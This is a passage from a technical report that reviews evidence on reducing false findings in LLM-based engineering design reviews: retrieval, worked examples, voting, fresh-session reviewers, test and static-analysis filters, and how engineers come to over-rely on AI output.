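4. The best matches go into the prompt. Doris and colleagues used up to 15.
5. The model answers and cites a passage for each claim, and a program checks that the cited passages exist.

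Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to part numbers and rule numbers, so some systems also rank passages by the words they share with the question. Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEMS-RAG*, combine the two rankings with this formula, in which κ is a constant:

score = 1 ÷ (κ + rank by meaning) + 1 ÷ (κ + rank by wording)

With κ = 60, a passage ranked third in both rankings scores 0.0317, higher than the 0.0307 for a passage ranked first in one and tenth in the other.

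The citation check in the last step only catches references to sections that don't exist, so someone still has to read each cited section to see whether it supports the finding.

### Where retrieval fails

The system may find the wrong passage. For the 3.3 V board, it could return the row with the supply pin's 7 V limit, or the datasheet of a similar chip. The reviewer could then cite a real document to support a false finding.

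A missing document causes a similar problem, because a search for the 15 closest passages returns 15 passages even if none of them is relevant. When Doris and colleagues asked for a rule that the search had failed to find, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus often replied that the rule was not in the text they had received, but LLaVA 1.5, a small open model, made up a rule.

Figures in domain documents are easy to lose. Doris and colleagues left them out of their search and treated tables as plain text. Azad and colleagues worked with the US manual on road signs and signals, which has 485 figures, many showing several signs. Their system extracts the figures and tables, identifies the signs in them and links each sign to the rules that govern it.

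When a program extracts a passage from a document, the passage can also lose the label that shows whether it is mandatory. The road manual labels each paragraph as a standard, guidance, an option or support, and only standards are mandatory. Without the label, a reviewer might report a departure from guidance as a violation, and so invent a requirement. Azad and colleagues therefore keep the label with each passage and rank mandatory rules higher. They report better search results and answers than with text-only retrieval, but they tested the method on questions about the manual, not on design reviews.

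### A student racing rulebook

DesignQA shows how much a weak search can lower a model's scores. Its 1,451 questions are about the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which students design and build a race car. MIT's team supplied drawings and test data from its own car. The table shows how GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored with retrieved passages in the prompt and with the whole rulebook in the prompt. The first three scores measure overlap with the right answer, and the last three are the fraction of answers that were correct, so 1 is perfect in every row.

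| Task | Random answers | GPT-4o with retrieval | GPT-4o with the whole rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a rule, given its number | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| List all rules on a subject | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Name a highlighted part of the car | 0.36 | 0.53 (no passages supplied) | 0.54 |
| Say whether a part is visible | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Check a drawing against a rule on dimensions | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
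| Check performance data against a rule | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The check on dimensions is the closest to a design review, but its scores are worse than they look. In 80 of the 120 questions the drawing complied with the rule, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 0.67, about the same as GPT-4o with retrieval. GPT-4 with retrieval scored only 0.30, or 84 wrong answers. Only 40 questions involved faulty drawings, so GPT-4 failed to approve the drawing in at least 44 of the other 80.

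Even with the whole rulebook, GPT-4o misread some drawings, and no document search can correct such errors. In one case it read 0.9 as 9, and in others it used a single dimension when the rule applied to the sum or difference of two. It also misidentified the steering wheel, column and rack as an impact attenuator or front hoop, which are unrelated parts.

Doris and colleagues tested this by giving LLaVA 1.5 the relevant passages. Its score for quoting rules rose from 0.11 to 0.70, but its score for checking dimensions rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, still well below the score it would get by approving everything. With the right passage, the model could quote a rule but couldn't reliably apply it to a drawing. LLaVA 1.5 was weak even by 2024 standards, so a current model would probably gain more from the same passage.

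*MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5 mini and a search that treats each page as a picture, which preserves tables and figures. It added a keyword search for questions that depend on exact terms. The system beat the best earlier retrieval results by a relative 32.6% on average. Applied to the average of the 2024 retrieval scores, that gain gives about 0.71 to 0.74, depending on which scores serve as the baseline, compared with an average of 0.72 for GPT-4o with the whole rulebook. Better retrieval and a newer model together thus seem to have roughly closed the gap between retrieval and providing the whole rulebook. Retrieval's advantage is its lower cost, since putting the whole rulebook in the prompt cost at least ten times as much in 2024. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and stronger ones have since overtaken it.

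### Nuclear storage and hazard analysis

In *RADIANT-LLM*, Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on design guidance for facilities that store used nuclear fuel. They split each answer into single claims and compared these with reference answers from experts. They also increased the collection from a few documents to hundreds to see whether the right passage would become harder to find. Context precision, their measure of retrieval quality, stayed between about 85% and 98%, as did a measure of how well the system recovered information from figures.

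Hallucination rates were substantially lower with the retrieval system than when commercial LLM platforms answered the same questions without it. The platforms did particularly badly on citations and often gave plausible but wrong numbers. They could search the web, but they had neither a controlled collection of documents nor a system that enforced citations. The comparison cannot show which of these two mattered more.

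Performance dipped at around 100 sources and then recovered. Ndum and colleagues suggest that randomness in the model's output caused the dip. Repeating the test several times at each collection size would help check this, because a random dip should not keep appearing at the same size.

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a hazard analysis assistant that requires an engineer to check its output between steps. The engineer writes a short description of the system, and the model derives requirements from it. After the engineer corrects these, the model proposes hazards in a fixed format, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries. The assistant then suggests ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, and calculates a safety level from them.

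To retrieve safety knowledge, the workflow has the model write a hypothetical passage that would answer the question, then searches for real passages that resemble it. This can help when a question and its answer use different words, but if the hypothetical passage is based on a wrong assumption, the search could return the wrong documents.

The abstract *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports a trial of a workflow on one limited manufacturing case. The workflow produced better and more clearly structured hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but it found a less complete set of hazards than experts working without it. The abstract gives no figures, and the workflow combines retrieval with new prompts, a fixed format and human corrections, so it is unclear how much the documents contributed. Beck, Kreutz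 and Drabek, who built an earlier proof-of-concept assistant at the same institute, had named hallucination and gaps in domain knowledge as reasons to keep experts involved.

The missing hazards matter more than the better format, because an engineer can delete a false hazard from a list but may never notice that a real one is missing.

### When the whole list is in the prompt

*Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* tested different combinations of material in a system that recommends circuit-design tools. All 82 approved tool names fit in the prompt, so the search could not fail. The table shows the share of recommended tools that were not on the approved list, for the newer generation of models without extended reasoning.

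| The model received | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 60.3% | 72.4% | 67.3% |
| Database records on relevant tools, plus all 82 names | 13.7% | 26.2% | 17.4% |
| The 82 names and an order to recommend nothing else | 2.9% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Records, names and order | 3.6% | 16.3% | 4.5% |
| All of these, with a required JSON format | 3.3% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

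Supplying the records alone removed most off-list recommendations. The instruction removed many of the rest, even though the records already contained the names. A design reviewer may likewise need an explicit instruction to report only violations of the supplied requirements, since having them may not stop it from adding its own.

Even with all the material, 35% to 63% of responses named at least one tool outside the list, according to the paper's summary. Individual models ranged more widely, from 33% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are much higher than those in the table because each response recommends several tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended 19 per response, and if each had an independent 13.3% chance of being off the list, 93% of responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.867¹⁹). By the same arithmetic, if 5% of the findings in design reviews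 are false, about 64% of reviews with 20 findings will contain at least one false finding.

The paper's audit covered the most frequent off-list names across all conditions. Of the mentions of these names, 59% were real tools missing from the list, 23% were slightly wrong names for listed tools, and 18% were labels such as "Practical Tips". When the model had all the material, about half of the responses had an off-list name, but only 17.5% recommended a real tool that the platform had not approved.

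### Choosing worked examples

The examples in a prompt should cover every verdict that the reviewer may need to give. For the 3.3 V board, a small set might look like this:

| Sample design | Expert verdict |
|---|---|
| 3.3 V signal into a 1.8 V chip whose input limit is 2.3 V | Faulty: the signal exceeds the limit on the datasheet page supplied |
| The same signal into a chip whose recommended operating conditions allow 3.3 V | Sound |
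| The 2.3 V chip again, with a level translator in between | Sound |
| The same signal into a chip with no part number | Cannot judge: the input rating is missing |

If every sample contained a fault, the samples would suggest that a review always ends with a finding. The first two samples are a matched pair, so the model has to use the input limit to tell them apart. The last sample shows that abstaining is an acceptable answer.

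*Retrieval-Augmented Generation and In-Context Prompted Large Language Models in Aircraft Engineering* (Silva, Marsh and colleagues) provides some evidence that examples make models more likely to decline questions they can't answer from the text. Four engineers wrote 80 questions about passages from aviation reports and patents, including many that the passages could not answer. Adding positive and negative examples to the prompt improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B by about 5% to 10% on average, with the clearest gains on the unanswerable questions. The models still often tried to answer those questions, sometimes with sensible information that was not in the passages. The results are preliminary and the models are old.

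Examples can also mislead the model, which continues the patterns in its prompt and may copy an example's fault as well as its format. If three of four examples lack a level translator, the model may report a missing translator on a board that doesn't need one. A wrong verdict in an example could cause errors on every board the model reviews. Using varied faults and having a second expert check the verdicts should reduce these risks. A team can test for copying by giving the model correct designs that resemble the faulty examples. The team should also keep the examples out of the test set, because the prompt already contains their answers.

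When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o review assurance cases, a detailed prompt with a worked example made the reviews more specific but hardly reduced hallucinations.

### Nine examples for a judge of sketches

Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, in *AI Judges in Design*, tested worked examples on rating early design sketches from 1 to 6, a task where experts rely more on judgement than on documents. Two experts and three trained novices had rated 934 sketches of milk frothers for creativity, uniqueness, usefulness and drawing quality. Three experts had rated 143 sketches of smartphone holders for uniqueness and for technical goodness, meaning how well the design suits 3D printing.

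For each quality, the model received text descriptions of nine sketches with their ratings. Edwards and colleagues chose sketches on which two experts had agreed, with ratings spread evenly from poor to good. In small preliminary tests, 15 or 20 examples worked no better than nine, and adding pictures of the example sketches didn't help. The model had to describe the new sketch and justify a rating before giving the number.

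Nine tests then determined how closely the model matched an expert:

- two measures of agreement (weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation)
- the average size of the rating error
- the average difference between the two raters, and the spread of those differences
- the correlation between their rankings
- the overlap between their top-rated sketches
- a test for a statistically significant difference
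- a test of whether the average difference stays within one point

On the first seven measures, a model passed if its result was no more than 20% worse than the result of comparing two experts with each other. The table shows how many of the nine tests each model passed, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the number for the first expert, then the number for the second.

| Quality | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, nine examples | o3, nine examples |
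|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2.0 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 7.0 |
| Uniqueness (frothers) | 2.0 / 2.0 | 5.3 / 4.3 | 7.7 / 7.0 |
| Drawing quality | 7.3 / 8.0 | 5.3 / 5.7 | 4.3 / 8.7 |
| Usefulness | 2.7 / 1.7 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 3.7 / 1.7 |
| Uniqueness (phone holders) | 2.7 / 6.0 | 7.3 / 8.0 | 3.3 / 8.3 |
| Technical goodness | 4.3 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 5.3 | 5.0 / 7.3 |

The models came close to the experts on uniqueness and, depending on the expert, on creativity and drawing quality, but none came close on usefulness. In one run, o3's creativity ratings differed from the second expert's by an average of 1.08 points, while the first expert's differed from the second's by 1.26.

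These results depend heavily on the passing rule, because a model can pass more easily when the experts disagree with each other. The two experts' kappa for creativity was 0.24, so a model passed that test with 0.19. The experts agreed most on usefulness, so passing there required the highest kappa. The results also depend on which expert the model is compared with. For the uniqueness of the phone holders, o3 passed 8.3 tests against one expert and 3.3 against the other.

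The detailed creativity scores from the first run suggest that the examples made GPT-4o's scoring about as strict as the experts' but didn't make it better at telling creative sketches from dull ones. Without the examples, GPT-4o rated sketches 1.9 and 1.7 points higher than the two experts did. With the nine examples and a text description of the new sketch, the gap shrank to 0.6 and 0.4 points, but the correlation with the experts' rankings stayed at about 0.1 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. The phone holders' uniqueness ratings were a partial exception, with rank correlations rising from 0.30 to 0.40 and from 0.45 to 0.48.

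In a design review, a model that only became less strict would reject fewer sound designs but miss more faults. That may still be worthwhile if the model currently rejects half of all sound designs.

### What each remedy can repair

These trials suggest that documents mainly supply missing facts, such as an input limit or the text of a rule, and that examples mainly show the team's standards, such as how serious a flaw must be before the team wants to hear about it. A reviewer that cites the wrong voltage therefore needs the datasheet, while one that demands production-quality error handling in a prototype needs examples of prototypes that the team accepted.

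Documents can also contain standards of judgement, as the road manual's labels do, and examples can fail to convey a standard that experts share, as happened with usefulness. Technical goodness may depend on facts about 3D printing that nine ratings cannot supply, in which case a guide to the process might help more than further examples. Edwards and colleagues did not test this.

The evidence is thinnest for design review. DesignQA and the aircraft study scored answers to questions, the tool trial counted names, and the sketch study compared ratings. None measured how often a reviewer invents a fault in a sound design. In hazard analysis, Wu and colleagues describe earlier work as mainly case studies and system descriptions. Their own models rated controllability poorly even with worked examples.

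None of these trials tests a reviewer with documents, with examples, with both and with neither on the same set of sound and faulty designs. A team with a few dozen matched pairs of designs could run that comparison on its own reviewer, counting false rejections and missed faults separately in each condition.

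## Which further checks remove false findings without losing real ones?

Supplying the right documents and asking for the reason before the verdict can prevent some false findings. A team can try to filter out the rest before an engineer reads the review, and can judge the filter by how many false findings it removes and how many real faults it loses.

On the invented board from earlier, the model's 30 findings included 10 real faults and 20 false ones. A filter that removes 12 of the false findings and one of the real ones raises precision from 33% to 53%. If dismissing a false finding costs $50, the filter saves $600. It loses far more than that if the missed fault leads to a $44,000 respin. If the fault would cost only $500 to patch later, the filter saves $100 overall, even though the gain in precision is the same.

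### Repeating the review

Since a model's output varies from run to run, a simple check is to repeat the review and compare the results. DRCY, the circuit-board review system by Dumont and colleagues at the company AllSpice, does this as part of a longer process:

1. AllSpice's platform converts the schematic into a list of parts, pins and connections.
2. A model sorts the parts on each page into functional groups, such as a voltage regulator with its resistors and capacitors.
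3. The system looks up each part's datasheet. A model picks the relevant pages, condenses them and scores the result out of 10, with pin functions counting for 40% of the score. After a low score, the system tries another source, up to five attempts in all.
4. Several copies of a reviewing model examine each group separately, using the schematic, the condensed datasheets and a checklist. Each gives a verdict on the pins.
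5. A consensus model merges these reviews. It keeps findings that several reviews share, checks any finding from a single review against the schematic and datasheets, and re-examines contradictions.
6. Another model combines findings that have the same cause, such as two swapped pins, into one comment.

A typical ten-page schematic takes less than 20 minutes. Dumont and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how many false findings the consensus step removes or how many real faults it discards.

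Mahmud measured how a plain majority vote affects both false and real findings, using the experiment in which three models reviewed every chip module five times. The table shows the number of errors on the 114 correct modules and on the 114 buggy ones.

| Model | Correct modules rejected: one review → vote of five | Buggy modules accepted: one review → vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 → 4 | 4 → 5 |
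| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 → 15 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 → 34 | 4 → 4 |

Voting never improved accuracy and lowered it by up to 1.3 points. It could have little effect because each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules. When the three models disagreed, the majority was right in 20 cases and wrong in 23.

A split vote is still useful as a warning. Unanimous verdicts were wrong in only 6% of cases, so a team could accept those and simulate the modules with split votes. For GPT-5.4, however, this would miss 28 unanimous errors.

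DRCY's consensus step has access to the schematic and datasheets, so it can reject a finding that they contradict. A team can also assign the step to a different model. But the step gives more confidence to findings that several reviews share, and Mahmud's results show that a model often repeats the same mistake. If all the reviews take the 3.3 V chip's limit from the wrong row of the datasheet, they will agree, and the consensus model may be less likely to recheck that value.

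Mahmud's result does not show that DRCY's method fails, because yes-or-no verdicts on short modules may vary less than lists of findings about a board. A fair test would run a single review, a plain vote and the consensus step on the same matched pairs of boards.

### Voting across models

Different models make some different mistakes, so combining them should help more than repeating one. Mahmud tried several combinations on the same 228 modules:

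| Rule | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 alone | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 6 | 1 |
| Reject only if both reject | 1 | 4 |
| Majority of these two and gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 1 |
| Accept the verdict if both agree, otherwise simulate | 1 | 1 |

Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, requiring both models to reject a module removes five of six false rejections but misses three more bugs. The majority vote of three models has 98.2% accuracy, but Mahmud picked this trio after seeing the results. When he chose the trio using part of the designs and tested it on the rest, accuracy was 97.4%, the same as the best single model's.

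The last rule works best and requires only nine simulations, because the two models agree on the other 219 modules. It succeeds partly because simulation also determined the correct labels. Even so, when the models disagree, running a test seems more useful than taking a third vote.

Voting can also give worse results than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

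Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of LLM judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. It recommends using a small set of trusted labels to choose between majority voting and methods that discount agreement among models with similar errors. A design team could use its expert reference as the trusted labels.

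### A second reviewer

A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation still has its earlier reasoning in the prompt, which may make it more likely to approve the result. *Cross-Context Review* tested whether reviewing in a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, each with five planted errors. The table shows the averages per piece.

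| Review | Planted errors found | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, with the text only | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Fresh session, with the text and the original request | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Same session, one review | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Same session, second review | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review was not statistically significant. The first version of the paper had reported such a lead, but the author, Song, withdrew the claim after finding that it came from one run and that the records of another could not be verified. The reviews also differed in language. The fresh sessions reviewed the Korean texts in English, which may have affected both the reviews and their automated scoring.

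In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) then tested whether a second round of review improves on one fresh review. In one version, the reviewer asked questions, another session answered them as the author, and a new session reviewed the text with these answers. In another, a new session reviewed the text again without any questions or answers. Song pooled the findings from both rounds.

| Review | Planted errors found | Other findings, without duplicates | Precision |
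|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 30% |
| Two rounds, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 20% |
| Two independent rounds | 3.10 | 9.70 | 17% |

The second round with questions and answers found 0.37 new planted errors per text and added 3.24 other findings, or about nine for each new error. In half of the texts it found no new planted errors. Song suggests that a reviewer who has to find something new will invent it once the obvious errors are gone. Some of the other findings may have been real, since a model wrote the texts and nobody checked those findings. The numbers are higher than in the first experiment mainly because Song changed the matching program.

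To remove false findings, the second reviewer has to judge the findings already on the list, because pooling a second list can only add more. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a process that does this for suspected software defects. In the first stage, one agent argues that a finding is real, while two others see only the claim, not the arguments for it, and try to refute it. Findings that survive go to more agents in a second stage, then through a practical test and a review by a model from another company.

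The process eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 suspected defects, but the project did not measure how many of the rejected findings were real. At least one was. The agents had unanimously dismissed it because they believed that only an impractically large input would trigger the defect. After a human overrode them, another agent found a much smaller input that triggered it.

The opposite error occurred earlier in the project, before the practical test was mandatory. More than 80 agents, including ten reviewers assigned to check the claim, agreed that a widely used program had a flaw. A fresh session then compiled the program and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist. All of the agents had relied on the same assumption, which was true for ordinary input but false for the input in question, so their agreement was little stronger evidence than one agent's opinion.

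One person ran the project and changed the procedure along the way, so its results can't show how much each stage contributes. The two cases do show that unanimous agreement that a finding is real, or that it is false, can be wrong.

### Testing the proposed fix

If the design is a program, its behaviour can settle many disputes. Jin and Chen built a filter for reviews in which the model rejects a program and proposes a corrected version. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification. There are four main outcomes:

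| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes and behaves the same | approve the original, since the fix was unnecessary |
| passes | fails | approve the original, since the fix broke it |
| fails | passes | keep the rejection |
| fails | fails | use only the benchmark's tests and let the model judge again, up to twice; if this settles nothing, keep the rejection |

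For example, a reviewer might claim that a loop should use "≤" instead of "<". If the changed loop reads past the end of a list and crashes while the original passes, the filter discards the finding.

The filter removed most of the false rejections on HumanEval, the set of Python tasks, and lost few bugs:

| Model | Correct programs rejected: before → after | Buggy programs accepted: before → after |
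|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% → 23.2% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% → 5.8% | 7.8% → 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% → 27.4% | 4.9% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 50.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 5.5% |

For GPT-4o, this means 78 fewer false rejections and three more missed bugs, or 26 false findings removed for each real bug lost. On the harder QuixBugs programs, the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 51% to 24%, while the share of buggy programs accepted rose from 14.5% to 16.5%.

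These results are probably better than a team would get in practice, because the filter uses the benchmark's own tests. A team with tests that good could run them on the original program and learn most of what it needs without a reviewer. Without them, the filter would depend on tests written by a model, and Cuadron and Gupta found that such tests often fail correct code. Faulty extra tests may also explain why the filter did not remove about a third of GPT-4o's false rejections, even though the correct programs pass the benchmark's tests.

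A test can also confirm a false finding. In the *Refute-or-Promote* project, one test appeared to reveal a defect in a library but had measured a calculation in the test itself.

### Proving that a warning is false

A single failing run can confirm a fault. Dismissing a warning safely takes more than a few passing runs, because the check has to cover every input that could trigger the fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a static analyser, which works out, without running the code, what values it could produce.

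Analysing a whole operating system in enough detail is impractical, so the EVIDENT system analyses a small part at a time. An LLM writes a short program that sets up the code around one warning. The analyser then checks whether the reported error is possible there. EVIDENT removes the warning only if the analyser rules the error out, and keeps it if the analysis fails or is inconclusive.

The LLM could still hide a real bug by setting up the code wrongly. For instance, it might limit a number to the range 0 to 16 because users normally choose such values, although the real program accepts any number. EVIDENT therefore checks three things before it trusts the result:

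- Each relevant input can take every value that its data type allows.
- The analysis reaches the line named in the warning.
- It does not skip earlier steps on the reported path to that line.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with two systems that leave the decision to the LLM: BugLens, an earlier filter, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All three used GPT-5.5 in this comparison.

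| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs lost (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid losing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |

EVIDENT removed 63.8% of the false alarms without losing a bug, yet it has the lowest accuracy, because accuracy counts a lost bug and a remaining false alarm equally. BugLens removed 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT but lost 14 bugs. It is the better choice only if losing a bug is less than 1.8 times as bad as having to check a false alarm (25 ÷ 14), which seems very unlikely for a device driver.

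*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in industry. The best LLM-based filter was 93% to 94% accurate, but its recall stayed below the 90% the company expected, so some manual review was still necessary.

Other versions of EVIDENT show which parts protect the real bugs. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and nothing checked its set-up, the system removed 116 false alarms but lost nine bugs. Requiring full input ranges reduced the loss to one bug, and adding checks on the set-up reduced it to none. When GPT-5.5 received the analyser's results and made the final decision itself, it lost four bugs and removed slightly fewer false alarms than the analyser alone. In three of those four cases, it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers.

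EVIDENT also lost no bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1 or GPT-5.4 mini, although it removed fewer false alarms (98, 94 and 78). But the sample has only 40 bugs, and a method that loses 5% of real bugs would lose none of 40 about 13% of the time. Li and colleagues developed the three checks on the same 200 warnings, using a different LLM, so the method still needs to be tested on new warnings.

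The warnings came from conventional analysers, which report the line, the type of error and the path that leads to it. An LLM's finding would need the same precision before a program could rule it out, because an analyser can't check a claim as vague as "This function may be unsafe".

### When nobody can run the design

A schematic does not run, and simulation cannot show that the designer chose the wrong part. But many findings about a schematic contain a smaller claim that a program or a person can check:

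| Claim in the finding | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "3.3 V exceeds the 2.3 V limit" | a program compares the two numbers | one number may come from the wrong row |
| "The datasheet limits this input to 2.3 V" | find the quoted line and confirm the part, pin and conditions | the datasheet may contain an error |
| "This pin is unconnected" | search the list of connections | the connection may be on a sheet that is not in the list |
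| "The requirements forbid this connection" | find the quoted requirement | the wording may be ambiguous |
| "This part is too expensive for a prototype" | ask an engineer who knows the budget | engineers may disagree |

Qiao and Dick's DEVICES system uses calculation to check whether parts are compatible before anyone draws the schematic. An LLM extracts the relevant properties from the datasheets and selects the operations to apply to them. Ordinary scripts then make the comparisons, such as checking the two voltage conditions for an SPI link. The system stores each value with a link to its datasheet, so an engineer can check where it came from.

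DEVICES judged compatibility correctly in 97.5% of cases on seven designs with 34 datasheets. That figure counts false alarms and missed faults together, so it does not show which is more common. The scripts remove arithmetic mistakes but will still compare a wrong number. The system also cannot read graphs, which rules out parts such as switching regulators, whose datasheets usually show efficiency as a curve.

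Rule checks work well for claims about connections, but a rule can be too strict for a particular design, as happened with the checker by Zou and colleagues. Using a rule check to delete an LLM's findings carries the opposite risk of discarding real faults that no rule covers. For example, a standard electrical check may pass a 3.3 V signal on a 1.8 V input because it does not use datasheets, so that pass is no reason to discard the LLM's finding.

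The easiest substitute for a test is to require each finding to quote the datasheet line it relies on. A program can confirm that the line appears in the datasheet, and an engineer can see within a minute whether it refers to the right pin. This would expose the invented 2.3 V limit on the chip without the diode, because the datasheet has no such line for that input. In Kumar and colleagues' test on text, requiring citations reduced false alarms and barely changed recall. Jin and Chen likewise suggest that a reviewer who rejects a program should quote the violated requirement and give an input that produces a wrong result, but they have not tested this.

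A missing quotation does not prove that a finding is false. The datasheet may give the limit only in a graph, or the reviewer may not have received the right page. EVIDENT's rule for inconclusive cases also suits circuit boards. It removes a finding only when the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise keeps the finding and marks it as unchecked.

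## What happens when engineers rely on these reviews?

However well a team filters a model's findings, an engineer still has to decide which ones to act on, and may trust them too much or too little. An engineer who over-relies on the model may believe a false finding because it cites a 2.3 V limit in confident, fluent prose, and add a level translator that the board doesn't need. The engineer may also send a faulty board to manufacturing because the model approved it. Too many false findings can instead cause alarm fatigue, where an engineer who has dismissed thirty of them skims the next finding even though it is real.

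Reducing either fatigue or overreliance can increase the other. Engineers tire of reviews that flag every possible problem, but they have little reason to keep checking reviews that are nearly always right.

### Can engineering students spot a wrong solution?

In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) measured how often people accept a model's mistakes. They first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice physics questions, 100 times each. It answered correctly in 76% of the mechanics trials and 57% of the electricity and magnetism trials. On two mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times.

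They then put four of GPT-5.1's solutions, two right and two wrong, into an online survey. Each solution had an answer and a brief rationale. Thirty-eight engineering students from one university judged whether each solution was correct, without using AI, and rated their confidence.

| GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
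| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones, so they were more often too suspicious than too trusting. (One sentence in the paper's results reverses this.) But 12 of the 16 right solutions they rejected were for a single question, which may have been harder.

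Students who used AI more frequently tended to make more mistakes (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.025). Students who struggle with physics may also use AI more, so this does not show that using AI weakens judgement. Students' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and several who accepted a wrong solution were highly confident.

The study's conditions made hallucinations easier to spot. Before the students saw the solutions, the survey had asked about their ability to spot hallucinations, and the problems covered basic material from courses they had taken. An engineer checking a long review may not expect an error or know the answer. Deutsch and Oca cite an experiment by Kabir and colleagues (2024) in which participants overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in nearly 40% of cases. The models, tasks and people differed, so neither figure is a reliable estimate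 for design review.

### How an AI draft can narrow the analysis

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI-written safety analysis makes engineers less likely to think of the hazards it leaves out. Suppose a model drafts the hazard list for a robot that cares for elderly people at home. The list covers collisions and mechanical failures, as general robotics texts do. An engineer who starts from this list may improve every entry without considering that a resident with dementia might not respond to the robot's warnings.

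Siddique calls this narrowing the "competence shadow" and attributes it to four mechanisms. For each mechanism, Siddique's model specifies what share of the engineer's ability to find further hazards remains.

| Mechanism | Effect on the engineer | Assumed share left |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | hazards outside the draft's categories are harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | checking the draft takes up most of the effort | 0.3 |
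| Self-doubt | the engineer drops some hazards because the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

Multiplying the four numbers gives about 0.10. An engineer who would find 85% of all hazards alone would therefore find only about 8.6% of those that the AI missed. If the AI finds 65% of the hazards, the total is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

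The engineer and the AI together find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would find alone. Siddique compares this arrangement with three others:

| Order of work | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI drafts, then one engineer reviews | 68% |
| One engineer analyses, and the AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
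| One engineer analyses, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

All of these percentages are theoretical, because Siddique chose the inputs as plausible illustrations and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The research behind them comes from other settings, such as a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023). That finding supports the general worry, but it doesn't justify the value of 0.3 for attention, which alone lowers the result by 17 points.

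The conclusion depends on how strong the shadow is. With the same 85% and 65%, starting from the AI's draft beats working alone if the engineer keeps more than about two thirds of the usual ability to find what the AI missed. Siddique assumes a tenth. With a shadow that strong, the AI itself would have to find about 84% of the hazards before the draft did no harm. (The paper gives this threshold as 74%, but its own formula gives 84%.)

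The table's 88% for separate work involves three engineers, while its 68% involves one, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. With one engineer in each case, the formulas give 84% and 68%, so working separately keeps most of its lead. But the 84% is too low, because the combined list includes everything the engineer found alone, which was 85%. The formula adds blind spots shared by the engineer and the AI without lowering the engineer's own score to match.

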